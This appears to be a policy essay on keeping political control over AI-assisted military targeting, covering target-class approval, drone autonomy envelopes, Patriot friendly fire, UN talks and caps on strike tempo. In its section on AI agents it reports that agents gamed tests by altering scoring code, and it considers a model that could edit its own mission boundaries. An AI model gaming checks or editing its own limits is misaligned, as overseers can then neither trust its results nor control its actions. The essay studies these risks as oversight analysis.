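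Oktenli concludes that as machines speed up war, people should exercise judgement earlier, when they have time and full information, rather than in the last seconds before a strike. He wants NATO's standards to require forces to establish who has authority and to validate the data before they act, at a point that others can inspect. He also worries about allies, because a national representative needs time to look at a target before deciding whether to refuse to take part in a strike, and a process that takes seconds does not allow for that.

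He concedes that the June raid was "centrally scripted" and not really an example of delegated authority, in which a commander has discretion within set rules. This weakens the raid as evidence for class approval more than he seems to notice. The planners knew all three sites by name and had confirmed which weapon would hit which target, so the raid was much closer to per-target approval, done well and in peacetime. When leaders approve a class, nobody has checked the launcher in the quarry, because nobody knows yet that it will be there. A successful raid on three well-studied sites can't show how reliably officers would apply a general rule to hundreds of unfamiliar ones.

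Oktenli accepts that the nuclear sites were an easier problem than a long and changing target list, and that forces can't script most operations. He still argues that, at any speed, there should be an identifiable point at which someone exercised authority and checked the data. This is reasonable, and authorizing a class of targets can meet part of that requirement. Leaders can exercise their authority in advance, and an inquiry can later read what they signed. But the staff must check the data again for every target.

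The age limit in the Marland document is meant to force that check. In Gaza in November 2023, according to Kingsley, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A one-hour limit would have stopped that strike, as well as the one on the school in Minab, which was based on nine-year-old information. Software could enforce such a limit by blocking fire orders when the latest sighting is too old. But a new picture helps only if someone compares it with the file.

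Class approval also preserves part of an ally's right to refuse. Each government can add its own exclusions before the operation starts, though it can't object to an individual target it never sees.

### How classes go wrong

Some categories are too vague to limit what a commander can propose. "Industry" could mean a missile factory, a cement works or a bakery that supplies an army base. Leaders who approve it may have only the missile factory in mind, but their commander is free to propose all three. A definition such as "plants that have made missile parts in the past six months" is more useful, because an analyst can show whether a particular building fits.

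Power stations, bridges and telephone networks are harder to approve as a class, because civilians and armed forces often use the same ones. NATO's members also disagree about what to call them. Under NATO doctrine, a dual-use site may or may not be a valid military target. Germany objected that such a site is a valid target by definition, since its military use is what makes it dual-use. The United States objected to another passage, arguing that an object either is a military target or isn't, whatever its other uses. If the Council approved "electric power" as a class of target, allied lawyers could interpret that permission differently.

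Approving a class in advance can't settle whether a dual-use site is a lawful target, because the answer depends on the site. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, explains that civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it effectively contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. One power station may supply a radar network while the next supplies only homes and a hospital. Human Rights Watch's *US, Iran Threaten Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure* (2026) reported threats by both countries, and on 24 July 2026 Trump said he was considering "a massive attack" on Iran. A government could still preapprove parts of a power grid, but only if someone had studied each station first, so class approval saves much less work for dual-use targets than for radars.

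Classes of target also tend to broaden during a war. In Gaza, the Israeli military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. The definition of a military target came to include lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former U.S. national security officials who said that the Trump administration had broadened target categories. NATO requires a commander to go back to the Council for a new target set, but officers can stretch an existing set without a vote, for example by deciding that a banker belongs to the "military leadership". Leaders could guard against this by asking for a regular list of the kinds of people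 and buildings that forces have struck under each class.

An approval can also outlast the reason for it. In 2003 Central Command treated senior Iraqi leaders as a class of time-sensitive target, and its list included its 55 most-wanted Iraqis. Stanley McChrystal, then a major general on the Joint Staff, said fleeting targets got a faster review but "all fit into pre-thought out criteria". American forces carried out 50 air strikes on these leaders. Human Rights Watch found that none killed the intended person, and that the four strikes it investigated closely killed 42 civilians.

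The criteria set out whom officers could attack, but the method of finding those people didn't work. Planners relied heavily on satellite phones, which gave a location accurate only to within 100 metres. On 7 April, a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in Baghdad, 45 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein might be there. The bombs killed about 18 civilians, and Saddam survived. A Pentagon official said the staff had not had time to estimate civilian harm adequately.

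Nobody stopped the strikes on leaders during the main fighting, partly because the staff couldn't assess results quickly enough. A Central Command official called the assessment process "broken". An expiry date might not have helped, since the whole invasion took only a few weeks. Political leaders could instead have made the permission lapse after ten failures. Commanders would then have had to explain what was going wrong before ordering the other 40 strikes.

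## The case for bounding what machines may do unasked

Approving a class of targets settles what forces may strike, but a person still orders each strike. In the Marland example, the air commander had to approve the attack on the launcher in the quarry. An armed drone could instead find the launcher, match it to a stored description and fire without contacting anyone. A government that allows this needs both an approved class of targets and an autonomy envelope, which sets what the machine may do without a person's approval.

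A government could approve all of Marland's launchers as a class and still forbid any machine to attack one by itself, or allow it only over empty mountains. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the ability to select a target without a person as the central feature of an autonomous weapon. Maven lacks this ability because it informs people, who then choose the targets. A missile that flies to a target someone has already picked lacks it too.

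Supporters of envelopes point out that even if a weapon attacks within seconds, leaders can decide beforehand where it may operate, for how long and against what. A timer or a limited supply of ammunition can then enforce some of those limits, no matter how badly the software performs.

### Six limits for one drone

Suppose the commander in Marland sends out an armed drone to hunt for launchers. The envelope for its flight might look like this:

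| Limit | Setting for one mission |
|---|---|
| Target type | Anti-aircraft missile launchers; never people |
| Area | A block of open country 20 kilometres by 15, leaving out two villages |
| Duration | 40 minutes after the drone enters the block |
| Number of engagements | Six |
| Conditions for aborting | A person or civilian vehicle within 100 metres, a poor match with the stored description, or a recall order |
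| If communications fail | Start no new attack and fly home |

Some of these limits are easy to enforce. A drone with six missiles can make at most six attacks, and one with an hour's fuel can search for targets for at most an hour. Americans designed weapons with built-in limits like these decades ago. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes a version of the Army's ATACMS missile meant to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that a person had selected. Each munition would then find its own armoured vehicle to attack.

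The target type is harder to bound. A minister may approve strikes on "launchers", but the weapon can only compare sensor readings with a stored pattern of, for example, shape and heat. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, calls this pattern the target profile and proposes that rules should govern it. A crane lorry that gives similar readings would fit the profile, whatever the minister intended.

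The last line of the table is the most awkward for political leaders. Forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam radio links, so a drone that flies home whenever it loses contact loses much of its value. But a drone that carries on without contact can't receive a recall order. If the allies exclude an airfield because Marland's foreign minister is about to fly from it, the exclusion won't reach that drone. Leaders would have to wait for the 40-minute time limit to run out, so setting that limit is a political decision as well as a technical one.

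### Automatic air defence

Armed forces have used envelopes against missiles for more than 40 years. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can search for, track and fire at objects that approach the ship fast enough and on a threatening course. On ships with the larger Aegis system, officers write rules in advance that combine criteria such as height, speed, heading and distance. Depending on the mode, the system either recommends a shot to the crew or fires unless they stop it. The captain decides which rules to switch on. Patriot crews on land can choose between similar modes.

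An envelope suits this work well. The weapon protects one ship or base and fires only at things already coming towards it, and few civilian objects move like a ballistic missile. The crew sit beside the weapon and can switch it off. The drone in Marland would have none of these advantages, because it would search for targets among farms and roads.

Even in air defence, the criteria can be wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

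The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for this category were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it came down to land. The battery also lacked communications that might have shown the crew what was in the air. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

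A person ordered the shot at the Tornado, but the F/A-18 case was more automatic. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's first rules on autonomous weapons, describes it in his 2018 book *Army of None*. According to Scharre, the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. An officer told the crew to make their launchers ready, apparently without intending them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

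In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It traced the friendly fire to identification equipment that worked poorly, weak links between the batteries and the rest of the air defence network, and largely automatic operation by crews who had learned to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

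The Tornado was inside the envelope when the battery shot it down. The computer applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were wrong for that war. Engineers had written them as technical settings, which a minister would probably not think to ask about. Yet a broader definition of an anti-radiation missile protects radar crews by putting allied pilots at greater risk. Churchill was asked to settle the same kind of choice when his air commanders disagreed about Window.

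### How small risks add up

The board's point about rare errors also applies to the drone in Marland. Suppose that 5 percent of its attacks hit something other than a launcher. A mission of six attacks then has 0.3 expected errors and about a 26 percent chance of at least one. The officer who approves the mission may find that risk acceptable, but 50 such missions would involve 300 attacks and 15 expected errors.

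| Share of attacks that hit the wrong thing | Expected errors in one mission of six attacks | In 50 missions | In 500 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.3 | 15 | 150 |
| 1 percent | 0.06 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.006 | 0.3 | 3 |

Many of these errors would do little harm, since the drone might attack a decoy or a burnt-out lorry. But if a fifth of them hit civilian vehicles, the first row would include three such attacks in 50 missions. The deaths on the bridge at Nis led NATO's leaders to restrict the bombing of every bridge in Yugoslavia, so three attacks could be enough to cause a political crisis.

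Each officer in this example approved only 0.3 expected errors, and nobody approved the total of 15. Leaders could prevent this by limiting the number of attacks that machines may make unasked during the whole campaign, as well as in each mission. A government that would accept three expected errors at the 5 percent rate could authorize 60 attacks, or ten missions, and then review the results before allowing more. Unlike a cap on the daily rate of strikes, this wouldn't slow the first ten missions.

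The errors may also cluster. If every drone runs the same software and one mistakes a certain model of crane lorry for a launcher, the others will probably make the same mistake. The average is still 15, but one campaign might have almost no errors and the next several dozen.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rate. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 trials without a mistake, and for 0.1 percent they need about 3,000. The trials also have to resemble the war, and Marland's army will paint, cover and move its launchers so that they differ from those in the trials.

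### Whether AI agents keep within their limits

Patriot's computer at least applied the criteria that engineers gave it. Newer AI agents, programs that choose their own steps in long tasks, have a worse record. METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented agents that gamed their tests, for example by altering the code that scored their work instead of doing the task.

Such behaviour can change whenever a developer retrains a model, so a defence ministry would need results for the exact model it planned to use, and new results after each update.

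METR's findings apply only partly to weapons. A software agent can write new programs, reach other computers and get around a restriction in a way its designers never considered. A missile guidance system that only compares radar images can't do any of this, and it has no test score to improve. Engineers can also put the clock, the area limit and the weapon release in separate hardware that the AI can't change. But war is harder than the software tests in other ways, because an enemy will jam and deceive the sensors.

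The evidence from AI agents is most relevant where a general-purpose model plans the missions or directs a group of drones. If that model can edit the boundaries of the permitted area, the boundaries are only as reliable as the model, so a government would be sensible to insist that the model can't edit them.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on who sets these limits is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection by machines, still cites the version of 25 January 2023, which CNAS (2023) published with notes by Scharre. That version covers the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons, as well as guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

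Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Designers must ensure that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or requests instructions if it can't. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, must not start selecting their own if they lose communications.

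Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon civilians and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before forces receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks while an operator supervises.

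Appointed officials decide whether the Pentagon may build and field such a weapon, engineers build limits into it, and commanders set the limits for each mission. The directive doesn't require the president to review the limits for a particular war, but a president can still ask to see them, and probably should under Cohen's "unequal dialogue".

More of these decisions may soon move to a new headquarters. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the schedule for setting it up. Such a command could write standard envelopes for many kinds of mission, which would make them more consistent and give civilian leaders one place to inspect them.

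### The Red Cross's limits and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants governments to agree by treaty on some permanent limits to what machines may do without human approval. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for example on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

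The ICRC would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. A tank is much less likely to change in that way. Under these rules the drone in Marland could hunt launchers, and might kill a launcher's crew, but it could not hunt the crew themselves. Human commanders would still decide whether to strike power stations and bridges, which is sensible because those categories are poorly suited to approval as a class.

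Governments have discussed such limits for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts (GGE on LAWS), listed most of the limits in the Marland table. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission without a person.

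According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft from November 2024 prohibited using such weapons without appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the drafters had replaced this with a statement that human judgement and control "is needed", followed by measures that states "should" take, a word that leaves them considerable discretion. The revised draft also did not specify a maximum number of engagements, so a state could set a limit of six or 600 and comply equally well, provided that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects.

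The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the system's operator. Shortly before the adoption, according to a machine-generated UN transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people name only a category of target and the system chooses within it. The case is different if people have picked out a particular formation themselves, so the old ATACMS design may well fall outside the definition.

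The chair's explanation means that a government can't avoid the rules on autonomous weapons just by saying that ministers approved "launchers" in advance. At the same session, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that machines may still carry out functions within limits a person has authorized, without constant human control. That comes close to describing an autonomy envelope, and it shows how much would depend on the limits.

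Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis for EJIL: Talk!, points out that the envelope is hard to apply to networks. A sensor may spot a target, a separate computer may check it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next, so it is unclear which group of machines the envelope covers. If 40 drones share a network and each may make six attacks, the commander has authorized 240 attacks, perhaps while thinking of only six.

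Several participants thought the final report was too weak. The ICRC had already complained that a July draft left out the restriction to objects that are military by nature. Austria told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

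Russia and the United States largely got what they wanted in November. The convention's review conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Brazilian ambassador said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." For now, each government sets its own limits on what machines may do unasked, and can leave that decision to its commanders or engineers.

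### Whether a supplier may set limits

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to set one of these limits itself. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The government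 has a reasonable point that such limits would give executives whom voters can't remove some control over how the country fights. Anthropic can reply that a maker knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does and shouldn't have to supply the model for a job it can't do safely. A supplier is well placed to tell the government that a model picks the wrong target in 5 percent of trials, but someone whom voters can hold responsible should decide whether to accept 15 such errors in a campaign.

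## The case for slowing the pace of strikes

Leaders who need ten minutes to judge a strike can set the pace of strikes to allow that time for each one. A tempo limit is a deliberate cap on the rate of strikes or a required wait before them.

The argument for slowing strikes starts from the fact that an attacker largely chooses its own pace. The United States chose to strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, and could have chosen 400. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which uses AI to shorten its own checks can't then use lack of time to excuse skipping the precautions the law requires. It calls for keeping the speed and scale of operations within what the people running them can mentally handle.

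Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about ministers in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*. They write that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and even junior commanders will have to approve most of them, and ministers must get used to bearing the political consequences of actions they don't control. A supporter of tempo limits would ask why ministers should accept this for a strike that could just as well happen a day later.

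But Tollast and his colleagues argue that safeguards by their nature slow a process, because each one adds a step. They are responding to the team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sensors to weapons, which listed as a principle that legal and ethical assurance must "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". A government can still make room for safeguards by using some of the time that software saves. If AI cuts a 72-hour planning cycle to 24 hours, adding 12 hours of review would leave the cycle at half its original length.

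### Caps, intervals, pauses and stops

The simplest limit is a daily cap. Marland's enemies could tell their air commander to strike no more than 300 planned targets a day. A cap is easy to understand and check, and it makes the commander choose the targets that matter most. But it does not set a minimum time for reviewing each target, so a tired staff could approve all 300 in an hour.

Leaders could guarantee time for review by forbidding strikes on planned targets until 12 hours after the staff nominate them. This wouldn't reduce the number of strikes. If the staff nominated 1,000 targets a day, about 500 files would be waiting at any moment, and 1,000 strikes a day could still go ahead. The delay is useful only if there are enough reviewers to read the files in that time. The information about a target also gets older during the wait, so somebody has to look at the target again before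 the aircraft leave.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a much shorter interval. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it wouldn't apply to defensive systems that must respond immediately. ARI relies partly on research on drivers of automated cars, which suggests that people understand very little of a traffic scene in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. Yet ARI also writes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't absorb and override a machine's recommendation. By that reasoning, five seconds is too short for an operator to review an attack, let alone for a minister to approve it.

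A required human step can also fail because of how the weapon works. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that crews would have to act deliberately before firing. The F/A-18 pilot still died, because the officer who readied the launchers didn't know or had forgotten that they would then fire automatically.

A scheduled pause, perhaps six hours every third day, gives the staff time to find out whether the strikes are achieving anything. In 2003 American forces went on bombing houses in search of Iraqi leaders partly because they couldn't assess the results fast enough. The enemy can also use a pause to repair a runway or move its launchers. General Short's complaint about the night-only rule for bridges applies here, because the enemy soon learns when a regular pause will come. Leaders could vary the hours of the pause and keep surveillance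 drones flying during it.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, by the journalist Brian Hudson in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes an automatic stop that takes effect only when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The AI system involved would then be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit.

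Hudson counts 13,500 American strikes in Iran and reports that Maven supported almost all of them, so a broad reading of "comparable missions" would halt most of the campaign after the school strike in Minab. A penalty that large would give officials a strong reason to decide that the evidence was not credible. A narrower halt, covering only fixed targets whose files nobody had updated in the past year, would address the apparent cause of that strike and be much easier for a government to accept.

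### A cap derived from review capacity

Leaders can calculate a cap on daily strikes from the number of targets they can review. Two panels that each work 20 hours a day and spend ten minutes on each target can review 2 × 20 × 6 = 240 referrals a day. Dividing 240 by the share of targets that staff must refer gives the largest number of daily strikes the panels can support.

| Share of targets referred | Most strikes a day | With a fifth of the panels' time in reserve |
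|---|---|---|
| 64 percent, the Kosovo share for fixed targets | 375 | 300 |
| 10 percent | 2,400 | 1,920 |
| 2 percent | 12,000 | 9,600 |

The reserve matters because targets don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random while the panels are sitting, a target waits about nine minutes on average when the panels are busy 80 percent of the time, and about 45 minutes when they are busy 95 percent. With no reserve, the queue keeps growing.

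Under the first row's cap of 375 strikes a day, American forces could have struck 13,000 targets in 35 days, slightly less than the 38 they took. But the cap would have spread the first day's 1,000 strikes over almost three days, which would have reduced the surprise. Leaders could avoid that by reviewing the opening strikes before the war and exempting them from the cap.

The table also shows how a government might cheat by loosening the criteria for referral. Cutting the referral share from 64 to 10 percent raises the cap more than sixfold without adding reviewers, so leaders under pressure would be tempted to do this and announce that review had kept up. They should decide which targets they need to see before they calculate the cap.

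Two reasons support capping all strikes rather than letting referred targets queue while the others go ahead. A long queue creates pressure to stop referring targets, and someone has to read the other files to identify any that need a political decision. At three minutes a file, reading 2,400 files a day takes 120 hours, or six more teams working 20 hours each. A government that could staff only two of those teams would have to cap strikes at 800 a day, however quickly its ministers made decisions.

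### The red card in a coalition

Allies also need time to review strikes. A country that lends aircraft to a coalition usually keeps a "red card", the right to refuse a strike that breaks its national rules. An officer called the red card holder uses it on the government's behalf. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University, the holder's team considers whether it is allowed to strike the target, wants to, and can with the weapons available.

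In a commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli worries that a targeting process lasting seconds leaves no "reviewable interval" in which an ally's red-card holder can see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis and still refuse the strike. He adds that NATO's current standards don't explain how a red card should work at that speed.

The red card holder also needs a way to verify intelligence and access to legal advice, as a Dutch air strike on Hawija, in Iraq, shows. In June 2015, during the coalition war against the Islamic State, Dutch aircraft bombed a site in the town's industrial area and killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence minister, Ollongren (2023), told parliament that the red card holder at the time was the commander of the F-16 detachment in Jordan. An official commission later found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, no means of checking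 what the Americans gave them, and no military lawyer present to advise the holder, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). Declassified documents obtained by Airwars show that the holder knew before the strike that the damage might exceed the official estimate.

Another hour would have been of limited use to an officer who had nobody to ask. The Netherlands later placed better-qualified staff in the right headquarters, and it now seeks written agreements on civilian harm with its usual partners before joining an operation. It would be sensible to set a minimum interval in such an agreement. The interval needn't delay the whole coalition, because staffs could send each target to the relevant ally as soon as they nominated it.

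Airwars also learned that at least one other ally had refused to carry out the Hawija strike. The refusal kept that country's aircraft out of it, but the strike still went ahead. Software could make this worse by offering a refused target to another country almost immediately. A coalition could slow that down by requiring that the first ally's reasons stay in the file and that a person read them before anyone reassigns the target.

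Hawija also shows how an automatic stop on strikes could fail if it depended on a commander's report. The morning after the strike, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form that asked whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence".

### What a slower force risks

The strongest military objection to slowing strikes is that the enemy also determines how fast an army must act. Tollast and colleagues report that the British army wants a single brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation that could present thousands of possible targets across thousands of square kilometres. One such army has 170 drone crews. A European general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day. Under a cap of 375 a day, striking one day's list would take eight days, and by then many of the targets would have moved or attacked. Many officers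 and officials told Tollast and colleagues that Russia doesn't feel bound by such rules, so slowing their own side down would be an unacceptable risk.

The Kosovo air war gives some evidence that slow or withheld approval can harm a campaign. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter of Lambeth's study, describes Yugoslav air-defence radars that switched on briefly and were gone before the air operations centre had approved an attack. NATO lost many opportunities this way and destroyed few missile sites. That approval was military, but politicians caused a similar problem by never approving strikes on the early-warning radars in Montenegro. As a result, the Serbs knew most of the time when attacks were coming, which put aircrews at greater risk.

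Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. General Michael Ryan, then the US Air Force chief of staff, said that air power could not directly stop the door-to-door violence in Kosovo and that the only way to stop it was to hit critical sites in Belgrade. *The Balkan Air War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, blames the need for unanimous consent for delaying those attacks by many weeks. During those weeks, Yugoslav forces were expelling Kosovo's Albanians. Nobody can show that earlier strikes on Belgrade would have ended the expulsions sooner, but if limiting the pace of strikes lengthens a war, it also prolongs the other harm civilians suffer in that war.

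Some analysts treat speed as the main source of military power. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a research fellow at America's National Defense University, argues that AI lets a force narrow its opponent's options before the opponent can respond, and that acting at this tempo brings more advantage than waiting for international norms to develop. Annett also says that AI can "compress opportunities for political intervention". A government may welcome that effect on an enemy, but its own opportunities to intervene would shrink too.

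### Whether faster targeting wins wars

Much of the belief in speed comes from John Boyd, an American military theorist who described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Officers often take this to mean that the side that completes the loop faster wins. But according to HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, Boyd thought the advantage came from disrupting the enemy's understanding of the situation, not from speed alone. By that standard, even a large number of quick strikes would count for little if they left the enemy's plan intact.

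Fast strikes can have military effects. The speed of Israel's air campaign against Iran limited Iran's ability to recover or to protect what it had left, according to The Jerusalem Post. The American campaign of 2026 hit more than 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

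The American air campaign against Iran didn't produce a clear victory. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) said the deal then under negotiation looked like "a draw at best", and *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) judged in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. Iran did this while firing more selectively than before. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes its attacks on Gulf energy sites and ports, chosen for their economic and political effect, as part of a strategy of attrition. Iran needed to hit only a few important targets, while the American force was striking several hundred a day.

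This is good evidence that a high rate of strikes isn't enough to win, but weak evidence that a lower rate would have done better. Perhaps no amount of bombing could have reopened the Strait of Hormuz. In Kosovo, Milosevic gave in to a far slower campaign, but he was under other pressures too, so we can't conclude from that war that a slower pace works.

Speed may even increase the number of political decisions, because a force that strikes quickly uses up the obvious military targets sooner. As the Iran war went on, the target list increasingly included sites that civilians also used, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. Such sites most need a minister's attention.

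Tollast and colleagues see a related danger that fast, decentralised targeting could wear an enemy down without defeating it. There is some evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can draw reconnaissance away from supply hubs, whose loss would hurt the enemy more. They also criticise goals of the form "XX targets in XX time", which appeared in the Digital Targeting Web's briefing slides. A staff can meet such a goal by choosing easy targets.

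### Which strikes can wait

Most objections to a tempo limit concern time-sensitive targets. Leaders can exempt those and still slow a large part of a campaign.

| Target | What sets the deadline | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| A missile in flight | It will land in seconds or minutes | None |
| A launcher in the open | Its crew may fire it or drive it away | No waiting period, but a recent sighting and an approved class |
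| A fixed radar | Aircraft must fly past it | A few hours, or a review before the war |
| A power station | The attacker's own plan | A day or more, with a political decision |

Shooting down an incoming missile protects people who would otherwise be hit, and waiting for a minister's approval could kill them. A strike on a power station can usually wait for approval, because the station will still be there the next day. A missile launcher is the hard case, because attacking it is an offensive strike that may prevent an enemy one.

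A limit that applied only to planned strikes would have covered about 9,000 of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, or roughly 70 percent. The exemption for urgent targets needs policing, since a commander who wants to avoid the wait can call a target urgent. Leaders could ask each week for a list of the targets that skipped the wait and how long each had been on file. A commander would then have to explain why, for example, a bridge that had been on file for three years was treated as urgent.

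### Escalation and circuit breakers

A separate argument for slowing down is that automated forces could turn a small clash into a war before any leader understood what was happening. Paul Scharre and others call this a flash war, after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, describes how the Dow Jones index fell more than 9 percent in five minutes. A large sale of futures contracts set off trading programs, which sold the falling contracts back and forth to one another. Human investors then made the crash worse by selling too. American markets responded with circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading when a price moves too fast.

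Military systems might behave similarly. Suppose two forces react automatically, and each answers every strike with 1.5 strikes on average. Each full exchange then multiplies the number of strikes by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If an exchange takes ten minutes, a single strike grows to about 130 within an hour. If one side instead launches only one strike for every two it receives, the multiplier falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the fighting dies down even though the other side has changed nothing.

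A one-sided limit on strikes can stop an accidental escalation, in which each side is only reacting to the other, but it can't stop an enemy who is attacking on purpose. A government could halt its own automated offensive strikes when they exceeded the number expected per hour, leave its missile defences running, and require a minister's consent to resume the strikes. An enemy who learned that number might try to trigger the halt just before attacking, so it would have to stay secret.

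Brown and his co-authors propose something more ambitious, an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too quickly, every side's AI systems would pause or reduce their attacks but continue reconnaissance. They admit that the main weakness of the comparison is that a stock exchange can halt all its traders, but nobody has that power over two armies. They also accept that an aggressor might seize what it wanted while staying below the threshold.

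The danger remains hypothetical. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) illustrate it with a fictional war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange. Neither side in their story had used fully autonomous weapons, which suggests that keeping a person in charge of each strike might not prevent escalation. The best-known escalations of the real war with Iran, such as the raid on Kharg Island, came from leaders' orders, so a circuit breaker on the machines would not have stopped them.

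### Whether rivals could agree on a limit

Brown and his co-authors cite the inspection regime for chemical weapons as a precedent. Inspectors can look for chemicals in factories and storage sites, but a software update could remove a tempo limit on the first day of a war. A minimum interval is even harder to verify, because only the attacker knows when its staff nominated a target. Outsiders could estimate the daily number of strikes from satellite pictures, but only after the attacker had exceeded the cap.

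Governments haven't come close to discussing such numbers. According to Human Rights Watch, the international declarations on military AI so far consist of abstract language about responsibility. ARI accepts that even a five-second delay could put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, but replies that American systems already cope with slow connections and late data. This is a fair answer to the objection if the delay is five seconds, but not if it is 12 hours.

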